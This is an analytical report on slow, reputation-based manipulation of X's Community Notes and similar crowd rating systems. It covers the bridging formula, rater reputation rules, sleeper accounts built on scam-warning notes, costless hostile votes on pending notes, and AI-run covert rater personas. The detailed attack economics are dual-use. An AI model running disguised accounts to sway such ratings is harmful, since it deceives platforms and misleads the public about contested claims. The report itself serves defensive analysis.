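# Slow Manipulation of Continuous Crowd Rating Systems Through Built-Up Reputation

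## How continuous crowd rating works and why it can be attacked slowly

A crowd rating system collects judgements from many people about an item, such as a product, a news claim or a proposed correction, and combines them into a result. Some of these systems run for a fixed period, like a public consultation, but a continuous rating system takes ratings at all times and keeps recomputing its results. Many continuous systems give more weight to raters with a good record. This makes reputation farming possible, which means behaving well for a long time to gain influence for later misuse. A sleeper account is one that behaves like an ordinary good contributor until its operator uses it for an attack. The best-documented continuous rating system is Community Notes on the social network X, formerly Twitter, where users write and rate short corrections to posts. The same problem would arise in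 AI if a developer let ratings of this kind shape its model's behaviour norms, the written rules or learned preferences that govern how the model answers and acts.

An attack on a scheduled consultation tends to come in a burst. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million, and in 2021 the New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. About 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal that broadband companies had paid for, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). The companies' contractors earned more than $4 million, though the office found no evidence that the companies themselves knew of the fraud. A single college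 student in California apparently submitted 7.7 million comments opposing repeal, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The process ignored commenters' past activity, so the fakers had no reason to start early, and their invented names had no further use once the docket closed.

When a continuous system weighs raters by their records, an attacker can gain influence by building a good record first. An account with months of sensible ratings can move results that a new account cannot, and it carries that influence from one item to the next. Decisions can also depend on very few ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, put the effective minimum for a note to appear on X at about ten ratings. With so few ratings, the soundness of a decision depends mostly on who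 the raters are.

### From proposal to verdict

Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) report in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* that the pilot displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings, regardless of the raters' past behaviour. Contributors tended to support notes from their own political side and mark down notes from the other, so the count partly measured which side had more raters. Twitter then replaced it with a bridging algorithm, which scores items higher when people who usually disagree with each other support them.

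Contributors are users whose accounts meet X's entry conditions. They write notes that add a sentence or two of context to posts that look misleading, typically with links to sources. Since September 2025, members of the public have also been able to run AI programs that propose notes. Miller and colleagues report that the largest of these, X's own Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes that reached display in June 2026. Contributors' ratings still determine which notes appear, so an attacker still has to manipulate those ratings.

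Other contributors then rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0 in the calculation. Contributors choose which notes to rate. Some come across a note while using the app, while others follow a notification or open a feed of notes that need ratings. This brings ratings in quickly, but it also lets a group of accounts all rate any note they choose.

The algorithm computes a score from the ratings and gives the note one of three statuses. A note that is "Currently Rated Helpful" appears under the post for everyone, one that "Needs More Ratings" stays pending and is visible only to contributors, and one that is "Currently Rated Not Helpful" is rejected. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Stanford researchers and X's Community Notes team, found that of the 1.85 million notes on record in January 2025, only 7.9%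 had helpful status, 4.0% had not helpful status, and 88.1% were pending. Although 59.7% of the 126.9 million individual ratings were "helpful", few notes received the kind of approval that the algorithm rewards.

### The scoring formula

The core of the algorithm is matrix factorization, a technique that became famous through the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how viewers would rate films. It looks for a few hidden numbers per person and per item that together reproduce the ratings people actually gave. Community Notes predicts each rating like this:

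predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful. It comes to about 0.17 on X's data.
- i_u is the leniency of the individual rater u. Someone who likes nearly everything has a high value.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint scores of the rater and of the note. They show where each sits on the main line of disagreement among contributors.
- i_n is the note score, the part of a note's support that shared viewpoint does not explain.

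The product f_u × f_n estimates how political viewpoint affects a rating. For a note with a viewpoint score of +0.8, it adds 0.4 to the predicted rating from a rater at +0.5 and subtracts 0.4 from the predicted rating from a rater at −0.5. If the first rater then approves of the note and the second disapproves, the formula has already accounted for most of that difference, so the note score barely changes.

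The algorithm infers viewpoint scores from who has agreed with whom, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. X places these scores on a single line, which usually corresponds to political orientation. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra dimensions might pick up differences in writing style or sense of humour, and the algorithm would then reward agreement across these unimportant differences.

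The computer fits all these numbers together by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is deliberately weaker for the viewpoint scores. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives their weight as 0.03, one fifth of the 0.15 applied to μ, i_u and i_n. The fit therefore favors explaining a rating by viewpoint over explaining it by the note's quality, and the note score reflects only what viewpoint cannot easily explain.

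A note generally needs a note score above 0.40 to appear. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public code also requires the note's viewpoint score to be between −0.5 and +0.5, which keeps out notes with a strong lean.

### A worked example with six raters

Suppose the raters' own scores are already fixed, with three raters at viewpoint −0.5 and three at +0.5. If we plot each rater's rating of the note against their viewpoint, scoring the note amounts to finding the straight line that best fits the points. The line's height at viewpoint zero (the intercept) is the note score, and its slope is the note's viewpoint score.

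If all six raters find the note helpful, every point is at height 1, so the line is flat, with an intercept of 1 and a slope of 0. If only the three at +0.5 find it helpful, the line rises from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. Its intercept, the height at the middle, is then 0.5, and its slope of 1 accounts for the difference between the two groups' ratings.

If 27 more people at +0.5 approve, the line still runs from 0 to 1 and crosses the middle at 0.5, so the intercept doesn't change. It would rise to 1 if the three raters at −0.5 switched to approving.

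The real system also subtracts averages and penalises large values. Selvam and colleagues subtract 0.17 for the general tendency and 0.17 for an average rater's leniency, so a "helpful" rating becomes 0.66 and a "not helpful" rating becomes −0.34. With those deductions, and with penalties scaled to the note's number of ratings, the results for the same cases are as follows.

| Ratings on the note | Plain line: intercept, slope | After averages and penalties: note score, slope | Above 0.40? |
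|---|---|---|---|
| All six helpful | 1, 0 | 0.57, 0 | Yes |
| Three at +0.5 helpful, three at −0.5 not helpful | 0.5, 1 | 0.14, 0.89 | No |
| Thirty at +0.5 helpful, three at −0.5 not helpful | 0.5, 1 | 0.20, 0.84 | No |
| Three at +0.5 helpful, nobody else rates | No single best line | 0.28, 0.69 | No |

The bottom row shows why the unequal penalties matter. When raters on one side support a note and nobody on the other side rates it, a flat line and a steep one fit the points equally well, so the penalties determine the result. Slope is penalized less, so more than half of the support is attributed to slope. The note score would stay below 0.30 however many more raters at +0.5 joined in. If X had set both penalties at 0.15, the score would be 0.47, and three like-minded people could have gotten their note displayed.

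X's live system is stricter with notes that have few ratings than the table suggests. Its penalties depend on the average number of ratings per note across the dataset, which is several dozen, so they weigh heavily on a note with only six. Even the unanimous note in the top row would fall short, which fits the effective minimum of about ten ratings.

The example also takes the raters' viewpoint scores as given, with three at −0.5 and three at +0.5, although these scores are what an attacker would most like to control. On X, the algorithm infers them from how each account has rated other notes. An account whose past ratings look like those of a conservative or a progressive therefore receives the matching score, whether or not its owner is one.

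Sparse ratings make it harder to infer a note's quality, even when every rater is honest. Truong and colleagues ran X's public code on simulated raters and notes whose true qualities they had set. When each of 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the notes that deserved it. When the ratings were as sparse and uneven as on X, it missed 30 to 40% even in the mildest conditions, with no polarization and no manipulation. The simulations share the algorithm's own assumptions, so the exact rates on X may differ. But most notes on X get few ratings, and the algorithm was reliable only for notes with many.

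### How long a result stays open

X keeps recomputing a note's score as new ratings arrive, so a note that passes 0.40 and is displayed can later disappear. To prevent flickering, in some cases X removes a note that reached 0.40 only if its score falls below 0.39. The threshold rises to 0.50 if many raters attach critical tags to the note, for instance that its sources are missing or unreliable.

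Reversals are common. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that reached display between December 2022 and June 2024, and 30.2% of them later disappeared. Display itself triggered many of these reversals. The number of ratings jumped once a note became visible, with people whose rating histories resembled the note writer's tending to add support and people with opposed histories adding negative ratings. Chuai and colleagues cannot separate sincere changes of mind from organised downvoting in these data, so the 30.2% measures how unsettled results are and is weak evidence of how often anyone attacks them.

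X locks a note's status after two weeks. An attacker who pushes a bad note over the threshold has to keep it there until then while the note attracts new raters, a difficulty that Selvam and colleagues say their estimates of attack effort leave out. If the note is still above the threshold at the lock, it keeps its status. An attacker trying to block a note may need much less than two weeks. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before a successful note appears, by which time a post has usually passed its peak of attention, so even a temporary setback can keep a note from reaching most of its readers.

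The lock applies only to notes. Each note can be manipulated for at most two weeks, but an account's rating history keeps growing, and the account can draw on all of it when rating future notes.

X publishes the algorithm's code and the data it uses so that anybody can audit the results, but it releases the ratings after a 48-hour delay. Outsiders can rerun the calculation to estimate the score of every note and rater, and researchers have learned nearly everything they know about the system's weaknesses this way. An attacker can do the same to see how the algorithm scores a set of accounts. Because of the delay, these estimates are two days old, which would hinder someone trying to influence a note the same day far more than someone working over six months.

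Meta runs its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. TikTok has one called Footnotes, and Google has brought the idea to YouTube. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, Meta has fully launched its version only in the United States and is testing it in sixteen Latin American countries.

Meta's version has the same two-week lock and also judges agreement only from contributors' rating histories. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it resists manipulation better or worse than X's. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, complained that neither Meta nor TikTok releases the kind of contributor data that X does. Evidence about X is therefore the best available guide to the other two, though each company may have added its own safeguards.

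### Brigades and slow attackers

Continuous systems are also subject to brigading, a sudden, organised rush of people or accounts to vote on one thing. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, documented a case in Columbia Journalism Review. A note correcting a post by an account named Shadow of Ezra reached helpful status about three hours after it was proposed. Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of a Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful. About a day later, the note had dropped back to "Needs More Ratings". The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and one other. The timing suggests that the subscribers' votes changed the note's status but does not prove it, because so many displayed notes lose their status anyway.

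It makes sense that this brigade was trying to take a note down, because bridging makes it much easier for a crowd to stop a note than to promote one. A note needs support from both sides, and one side can withdraw its own support but can't supply the other's. Thirty supporters from one side could not get the note in the table past 0.20. But adding six hostile ratings, all from raters at +0.5, to the unanimous note lowers its score from 0.57 to about 0.25.

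A brigade is also visible, because hundreds of ratings land on one note within hours, often after a public appeal. The people who respond bring whatever rating histories they already have, while a slow attacker prepares those histories in advance. During the preparation, the attacker's accounts rate notes much as other contributors do, with no target and no surge. The attack itself may consist of a dozen ratings on a note that would have received about that many anyway, so the defences X built against sudden rushes have less to detect.

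To get a note displayed by this route, an attacker needs accounts whose ratings are counted. X and Meta both require accounts to be at least six months old, Meta ignores a contributor's first ratings until there are ten of them, and X discards the votes of raters who disagree with the final outcome too often. The accounts also need to seem to disagree with each other. If they all sit at the same point on the line, the algorithm attributes their joint approval to the slope, as it did with the thirty supporters. If their rating histories place them on both sides, the algorithm cannot distinguish their coordination from real agreement. Selvam and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus, and they produced it in simulations on X's real rating data. The attacker must also avoid detection while building up the accounts, because an account that X removes in its fifth month wastes five months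 of work. Keeping notes from appearing is easier, since hostile ratings from a single side can be enough.

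## How an account earns influence and what that costs

Before its votes count on X, an account must be at least six months old, have a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules, wait to be admitted, and build a record of ratings that agree with final results. The age requirement takes the longest, so an attacker who starts with new accounts has to plan six months ahead.

The phone number must come from a carrier that X trusts. Birdwatch's *Signing up*, an early version of the rules, also barred contributor accounts from sharing a number, so an attacker needed a separate one for each account. In 2022 Twitter accepted only American carriers, but the program has since opened to other countries. Selvam and colleagues treat maintaining accounts as the main cost of an attack and estimate it at about $3 per account per month, based on cheap prepaid phone plans. Meta accepts two-factor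 authentication in place of a verified number.

Eligible accounts still have to wait to be admitted. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, X said it admits applicants every week through a randomized process. An attacker therefore can't choose when a given account gets in, but one with months to spare can wait. A few dozen extra accounts would hardly change the size of the program. X told the committee it had 800,000 contributors, and *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street Institute, found 1.4 million participants in X's enrollment data in March 2026.

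New contributors can rate notes immediately but must earn the right to write them. Each account has a Rating Impact score, which starts at zero, rises when a rating agrees with a note's eventual status and falls when it disagrees. An account can write notes once its score reaches five. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), X withdraws this right if at least three of a contributor's last five notes end up with "not helpful" status. An attacker may have little use for this right, because an account can rate other people's notes without it.

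### The score that decides whose votes count

A separate number, the rater reputation, decides whether an account's votes affect results. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of X's documentation as it stood in 2024, gives this formula:

rater reputation = (s − 10h) / t

- s is the number of valid ratings that matched the note's final status.
- h is the number of notes the account rated helpful although other raters had overwhelmingly tagged them as harassment or abuse.
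- t is the number of all valid ratings the account has made.

The algorithm scores notes in two rounds. The second round includes only raters who have a reputation of at least 0.66, have made at least ten ratings on notes with five or more ratings, and have at least one valid rating. X called these rules a first approach and promised improvements, so the thresholds may have changed since.

A rating is valid if the contributor made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first received a helpful or not helpful status. The note also has to end up with one of those statuses, because otherwise there is no result to compare the rating with. If a note's status flips between the two, ratings made before the latest flip can still be valid.

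The time limits are meant to stop contributors from copying known outcomes. X publishes all ratings after 48 hours, and contributors can see a note's status as soon as it changes. Without the limits, a new account could rate hundreds of old notes to match their statuses and have a perfect record by the end of the day. Late ratings still affect the note, but not the rater's reputation.

An account farming reputation must therefore predict results on fresh notes, which are plentiful. R Street's figures imply that about 280 notes a day reached one of the two statuses between September 2025 and March 2026. A regular rater could collect 100 valid ratings within weeks, so the six-month age rule takes longer to meet.

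### How many mismatches an account can afford

An account with 100 matching ratings and no votes for abusive notes can add 51 mismatches and still pass, since 100/151 is 0.662. One more would bring it down to 0.658, and the algorithm would stop counting its votes. In general, an account can add roughly one mismatch for every two matches.

| Matching ratings (s) | Abusive notes rated helpful (h) | Mismatches the account can afford | Reputation at that point |
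|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.667 |
| 100 | 0 | 51 | 0.662 |
| 200 | 0 | 103 | 0.660 |
| 100 | 1 | 36 | 0.662 |
| 100 | 4 | None, already excluded | 0.600 |

Supporting a single abusive note brings this account the same penalty as fifteen mismatches. This strongly deters helping a harassment campaign, but supporting a misleading note written in polite language carries no such penalty.

The cut-off of 0.66 is also easier to meet than it looks. R Street found that, among notes that received a verdict, 68.5% of human-written notes and 88.8% of AI-written notes were judged helpful. An account that marked every note helpful without reading it would therefore match the verdict more than 66% of the time, provided its valid ratings were spread evenly over those notes. The formula's main obstacle to this is the abuse penalty. At 70 matches out of 100, one vote for an abusive note reduces the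 score from 0.70 to 0.60.

A rater who just passes the cut-off, at 0.67, has the same influence in the second round as one at 1.00. Further matches only give the rater room for future mismatches. This limits each account's influence, however long its operator cultivates it, so an attacker needs a group of accounts. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, bad raters who made up only 5 to 20% of the total could keep targeted helpful notes from appearing.

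Contributors who write notes must pass two more tests before their votes count. First, X takes the share of their notes that became helpful and subtracts five times the share that became not helpful, and the result must not be negative. Second, the average score of their notes must be at least 0.05. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, 10.4% of human-written notes with enough ratings became helpful and 9.0% became not helpful. An author with that average record would fail the first test with a score of about −0.35, and the algorithm would ignore their votes. Someone who never writes notes faces neither test, so an account meant only for voting has a reason not to write any.

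The reputation score measures agreement with the eventual result, which may be wrong. *Auditing the Auditors* raises the concern that this creates pressure to conform, because contributors who repeatedly disagree risk losing influence and access. An honest contributor who thinks the majority is wrong has to give up some reputation to vote that way. The operator of a sleeper account has no stake in most notes and can vote with the majority without giving anything up.

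### Votes that cost no reputation

Most notes never reach a final status, and ratings on them count toward neither s nor t. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that 88% of notes were still pending in October 2026, a share that had been fairly stable for three years. An account can therefore rate a large part of the program's notes without affecting its reputation.

Suppose the account with 100 matches votes "not helpful" on 60 accurate notes about a politician its operator wants to protect. If all 60 notes still reach helpful status, its reputation falls to 100/160, or 0.625, and it loses its influence. If all 60 stay pending, and therefore hidden, its reputation remains at 1.00. The account loses reputation only for hostile votes that fail to stop a note.

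Hostile votes on a note that is already on display usually don't reduce an account's reputation either. They come after the note's first status, so they aren't valid, and the account loses nothing if the note stays up or drops back to pending. If the note falls to "not helpful", votes cast before the change and within the first 48 hours become valid and count as matches. By the documented rule, an account that helps bring down a good note this way would gain reputation.

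Miller and colleagues found that 54% of pending notes had fewer than ten ratings, the effective minimum for display, so the other 46% had enough raters but not enough agreement. R Street describes a filter that holds back notes with sharply one-sided support, even when they have dozens of mostly positive ratings. An attacker would often care about these notes, because contested subjects produce one-sided support even without manipulation.

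*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a case from the Los Angeles mayoral election. Influencers claimed that officials were rigging the ballot count against the candidate Spencer Pratt, after one of them posted screenshots of the Associated Press website taken while it was updating its totals. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and both people and AI programs wrote notes correcting it. None of the notes got through the rating process. Under the reputation formula, contributors gained no reputation by supporting these corrections and lost none by voting them down.

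X can't easily close this gap, because a pending note has no result to check a rating against. If X treated support for a pending note as an error, it would punish honest people who backed the corrections in Los Angeles, while treating opposition as an error would punish people who rightly rejected a bad note.

### Building trust on easy notes

The formula does not depend on a note's subject. A correct rating on a warning about a fake cryptocurrency site adds as much to an account's reputation as a correct rating on a note about an election, and the account can later use that reputation on either kind of note.

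Easy notes are also more likely to be displayed. R Street found that 8.9% of all human-written notes were displayed, but only 5.7% of those about politics. Many ratings from an account that rates mostly political notes will never count, while an account that sticks to scams can build a record faster and with fewer mismatches. Scam notes are plentiful. R Street lists a service that detects cryptocurrency scams among the sources that human-written notes cite most often, and Columbia Journalism Review describes one account, Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe, that wrote more than fifty thousand notes in a year to warn people about deceptive websites.

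This makes a sleeper account hard to recognise from its record. Its ratings on scam warnings may be accurate and useful, and if it did nothing else, X would want more contributors like it. An honest volunteer who dislikes politics would have much the same history. With 100 matches from scam warnings, the account could then have 51 mismatches on election notes, and the formula would treat them as the ordinary errors of a mostly reliable rater.

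Ratings of easy notes, however, give the algorithm little evidence of an account's viewpoint, because nearly everyone agrees about those notes. An account that has rated only easy notes will sit near the middle of the line, so an attacker who wants accounts on opposite sides has to rate some contested notes too.

### What AI labour changes

Keeping dozens of accounts active for months used to require many people or a lot of patience. Selvam and colleagues estimate that a rating costs about five cents in human labour and that automation could reduce this to almost nothing. They also note that no Community Notes product has a public interface for submitting ratings, so an AI program would have to use an ordinary account.

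There are few published figures on the cost of AI-run personas, accounts in which a program poses as a human contributor over a long period. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from the AI note writers that X openly allows. They show whether a program can earn and keep standing with human raters, though writing notes is a different job from covert rating.

An AI writer needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number, and the account can't already be a Community Notes contributor. An automated test then checks the writer's 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of them must have working links, and a classifier must rate at least 98% as free of harassment and abuse. Another model predicts from the text whether people will find each note helpful, and enough of the notes must score well.

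Miller and colleagues report that 65 accounts had begun this test by the time of their study. Thirteen never submitted the 50 notes. Of the 52 that did, only five failed, so most operators who make a serious attempt seem able to pass. Thirty-two accounts went on to publish notes for human raters to judge.

X then lets a new AI writer submit ten notes a day. Its later quota depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that become helpful minus the share that become not helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. AI writers with at least 100 more helpful than not helpful notes over the past 90 days can also see ratings of their own notes as they arrive, grouped by the raters' viewpoints. Other users have to wait 48 hours for rating data.

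R Street counted 93 AI-written notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, found that an AI program called Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes in about eleven weeks, more than any other contributor. In R Street's data, which run to March 2026, 18.0% of AI-written notes were displayed, twice the rate for human-written notes. Part of this difference may come from AI writers choosing better posts to annotate, since X gives them lists of posts on which users have asked for a note.

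Six accounts that X operated wrote 55% of the helpful notes in September 2026 and more than 90% of all notes by AI writers. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported these figures in October in the *Briefing* that DiResta co-wrote. They corrected an impression left by its earlier reporting, which found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May. Indicator had described the people behind those contributors as hobbyists and researchers, which suggested that a few outsiders with modest means were producing half of the program's output.

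The correction makes the figure weaker evidence that attacks are cheap. The figure still shows that automated contributors can win approval from human raters thousands of times a month. According to the *Briefing*, X's programs produced about 240,000 drafts in June for about 3,600 helpful notes, and an unpaid outsider would struggle to afford that many drafts. Miller and colleagues stress that X's writer faces the same entry test and quotas as everyone else's. But X can run its own models and search its own posts for free, while others have to pay.

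DiResta's program gives a better idea of what one person can do. It finds requests for notes about US elections, searches for evidence and drafts corrections, with several AI models checking each other's work. She still approves each note by hand because the system is sometimes unreliable. Many government websites block automated visitors, so the program often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere.

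X labels notes by its permitted AI writers as AI-generated on the rating form, and the public enrollment data identify the accounts. These writers can use the interface to find posts and to propose, check and delete notes, but they can't rate anyone's notes, so even the most successful one has no vote on which notes X displays. A covert AI rater would have a vote without being labeled as AI.

Some accounts are already automated outside the official interface. Columbia Journalism Review gives Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe as an example. Its fifty thousand notes in a year average about 137 a day, and nothing suggests that it is doing anything worse than warning people about scams, but it shows that a very active account can stay in the program for a long time without an AI label. X's data don't mark such accounts as automated. R Street identified AI writers by their enrollment status, so its figures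 for human contributors probably include some programs too.

Rating is also easier than writing. A note writer has to find evidence and persuade people who usually disagree, while a rater only has to predict the result often enough to stay above 0.66. AI writers already make similar predictions. X's program drops drafts it predicts will fail, and it sometimes deletes a published note after only three or four ratings. A program could probably keep a rating account in good standing at very little cost, although the success of AI writers with notes doesn't prove this. An operator who automated the ratings would still need a phone number for each account and have to wait six months before any could join.

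## When an attacker spends a reputation, and rules that limit what it can buy

An account with a good record takes months to build, and its operator can either keep it or use it up in an attack. Economists have mostly studied this choice for sellers. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) models a patient seller who wants buyers' trust but would gain from cheating them. Many models assume that a few sellers never cheat, but in Pei's model every seller is tempted to, and buyers don't know how strongly. The seller does best by changing her policy over time.

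Using up a reputation makes sense when the attack is worth more than keeping the account. Suppose an account can cast a few slanted votes a week without endangering its standing, and its operator values these at one unit a week. If there is a 2% chance each week that X removes the account, it will last about 50 weeks on average, so an attack that ruins it has to be worth more than about 50 units. But if the operator only cares about an election three weeks away, keeping the account is worth at most three units, and almost any attack is worth losing it for.

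A shop makes money on every honest sale, which gives it a reason to protect its reputation. The operator of a sleeper account gains nothing from accurately rating a scam warning except the chance to misuse the account later. Theories that rely on the profits of honest trade therefore overstate what this operator has to lose.

### Known patterns

Research on online marketplaces has named the usual ways of spending a reputation. In an on-off attack, an account alternates good and bad behaviour so that its average never falls too far. In a camouflage attack, a rater gives fair ratings until the system trusts it and then gives unfair ones. Zhang (2012), in *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors*, also lists several tricks that the researchers Kerr and Cohen had described among sellers:

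- Value imbalance means earning a reputation on small sales and cheating on a large one. It works wherever every transaction has equal weight.
- Exit is a burst of cheating by a seller who is about to leave the market and has no further use for a good name.
- Re-entry means returning under a new name after ruining the old one.
- Reputation lag is the time between taking a buyer's money and the buyer finding out that nothing is coming. Until the first complaints arrive, the seller can cheat any number of people.

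Zhang mentions three men who rated each other favourably several times and later sold a fake painting for a very high price. On Community Notes, earning trust on scam warnings and then using it on election notes is a form of value imbalance. Community Notes also has reputation lag, because an account can cast many bad votes before the first verdict counts against it.

For an undergraduate project, Zhang tested four published methods of handling unfair ratings against six rating attacks in a simulated marketplace. Every method failed against at least one attack. Zhang then combined the methods, first discounting ratings from distrusted raters and then filtering the rest, and most combinations withstood all six attacks. The simulated attackers used only those six strategies, so the results are stronger evidence that the individual methods are vulnerable than that the combinations are secure.

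One remedy for value imbalance is to make reputation depend on the stakes. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (Gaur and Sharma, 2011) makes each gain or loss proportional to the size of the sale, so that a seller can't make up for one big fraud with a few small honest deals. Notes have no price, so X would need some other measure of importance, such as how many people saw the post. The paper also describes an older scheme, Trunits, that would help with the lag. A seller has to put some "trust units" in escrow before each sale and gets them back, with a bonus, only if the buyer is satisfied. Under such a scheme, a rater would have to put units in escrow for each vote when casting it, and couldn't cast twenty votes without enough units to cover them all.

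### Returning under a new name

A ruined reputation matters only if its owner has to keep it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out what a community loses when anyone can drop a bad name and take a new one for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other player loses 1. After every round, some players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheat who has changed names.

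When names are permanent, almost everyone can cooperate because players punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, but a cheat who can freely take a new name escapes the punishment. Established players therefore have to discourage starting over by sometimes cheating newcomers while the newcomers cooperate. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. If a share α of the players leaves each round, the dues reduce the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), which is about 0.95 when a tenth of the players turn over. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Trusting newcomers except after a round in which someone cheated would help little, because with enough players somebody cheats by mistake in almost every round.

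X's six-month wait works as dues, because it stops an operator who ruins one account from immediately coming back with a new one. In the model, however, each player has one name at a time, and the dues only have to outweigh the gain from cheating one partner. A real operator can wait out the same six months with fifty accounts at once. At the $3 per account per month that Selvam and colleagues estimate, the wait costs $18 an account, or $900 for all fifty, and influencing an election may be worth far more than that.

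Raising the price enough to deter rich cheats also keeps out poor but honest players, as Friedman and Resnick found with entry fees. They preferred to give each person a single permanent pseudonym, which requires a trusted intermediary to check that nobody gets two.

### Long and short memories

A reputation can also wear out without any change of name. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) study a long-lived player who deals with a series of short-lived partners. The player either always behaves well or is an opportunist, and the partners see only noisy evidence of past actions. They prove that an opportunist can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that goes against its own interests. After a long good record, one more piece of evidence barely changes the partners' beliefs, so a small lapse does its reputation almost no harm.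 The opportunist therefore keeps lapsing, and the partners eventually learn what it is. Cripps and colleagues point out that this result depends on the noise. If partners saw every action perfectly, a single lapse would expose the opportunist, and the fear of exposure could keep it honest permanently.

This offers little protection against sleeper accounts. The theorem doesn't limit how long exposure can take, and a sleeper only has to avoid exposure until its target appears. The partners in the model also draw every justified conclusion from the record, while X's formula mainly checks an average and would miss, for example, that all of an account's mismatches concern the same politician.

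The formula that X documented counts old ratings as much as new ones. If X ignored old ratings, a sleeper would lose the reputation it had built up, but a past attack could also stop counting against it. Liu and Skrzypacz, in *Limited Records and Reputation*, model a long-lived player whose partners see only its last K actions, and find that this limit changes behaviour dramatically. Trust builds gradually, even among partners who know they are dealing with an opportunist. These partners benefit from the rising reputation while it lasts, at the expense of less informed partners who come later.

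Very fast forgetting can remove any reason to behave well. In a model from the thesis *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, partners sample past periods at random and are less likely to see older ones. If that likelihood falls quickly enough with age, the long-lived player always takes the best immediate payoff.

Good and bad ratings don't need to last equally long. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) models a market where sellers' quality changes over time and buyers leave honest feedback. If average quality is low and records last forever, trade eventually stops, because every seller sooner or later gets a bad mark and never sells again. The market can survive if bad marks last a long time and good ones expire quickly. Bad sellers then stay marked for longer, which raises the average quality of sellers with no record, so buyers are willing to try them. Kovbasyuk and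 Spagnolo note that Elul and Gottardi had recommended the reverse for credit records, forgetting defaults and remembering repayments.

Their main model leaves out sellers who plan ahead, though they report similar results with such sellers included. Making good marks expire quickly also helps against reputation farming, because an attacker can't store up credit and has to keep rating well until the day of the attack.

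### One account under five rules

To compare the rules, suppose an account makes 200 good ratings, which match the verdict, and then 20 bad ones, which don't. Under the first four rules below, its ratings count while its score is at least 0.66. Assume for now that each verdict arrives before the next rating.

- Long memory: the score is the share of good ratings among all the account's ratings.
- Fast forgetting: the score is the share of good ratings among the last 30.
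- Split memory: the score is again a share, but it includes good ratings only from the last 30 and bad ones from the last 300.
- Slow gain, quick loss: the score starts at zero, rises by 0.01 with each good rating up to a maximum of 1, and halves with each bad one. Valapu, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance*, propose a rule of this type for companies that make and sell computer chips.
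- Capped tally: the account's weight is its good ratings minus its bad ones, but never more than one vote per note.

The last column gives the typical score of an honest rater who misses the verdict one time in ten.

| Rule | After 200 good | After 20 bad | Bad votes that count | Good ratings needed to regain the vote | Honest rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long memory | 1.00 | 0.91 | 20 | None | 0.90 |
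| Fast forgetting | 1.00 | 0.33 | 11 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Split memory | 1.00 | 0.33 | 11 | 285 | 0.47 |
| Slow gain, quick loss | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 66 | 0.18 |
| Capped tally | 1 vote | 1 vote | 20 | None | 1 vote |

A patient attacker gains the most under long memory. All 20 bad ratings count, and the account could add 83 more and still pass. With fast forgetting, the account loses its vote after 11 bad ratings but needs only 20 good ones to get it back. The difference in recovery is greater for an account with a long history of bad ratings. After 200 good ratings and 400 bad ones, it would need 577 good ratings to regain its vote under long memory and still only 20 under fast forgetting.

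Fast forgetting also allows an on-off attack. An account that repeats a cycle of 20 good ratings and 10 bad ones always has 20 good ratings among its last 30, so it never loses its vote. Long memory allows about the same share of bad ratings over time. Fast forgetting therefore limits the size of a single burst of bad ratings, but not the amount of abuse over a year.

With slow gain and quick loss, an account that has just reached 0.66 must make 33 good ratings for every bad vote that counts. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that an honest rater who is wrong one time in ten averages 0.18 and would rarely have a vote. To average 0.66, a rater could be wrong only about 3% of the time. Split memory has a milder version of the same problem, with a limit of about 5%. Gentler numbers would let in more honest raters, but also more bad votes.

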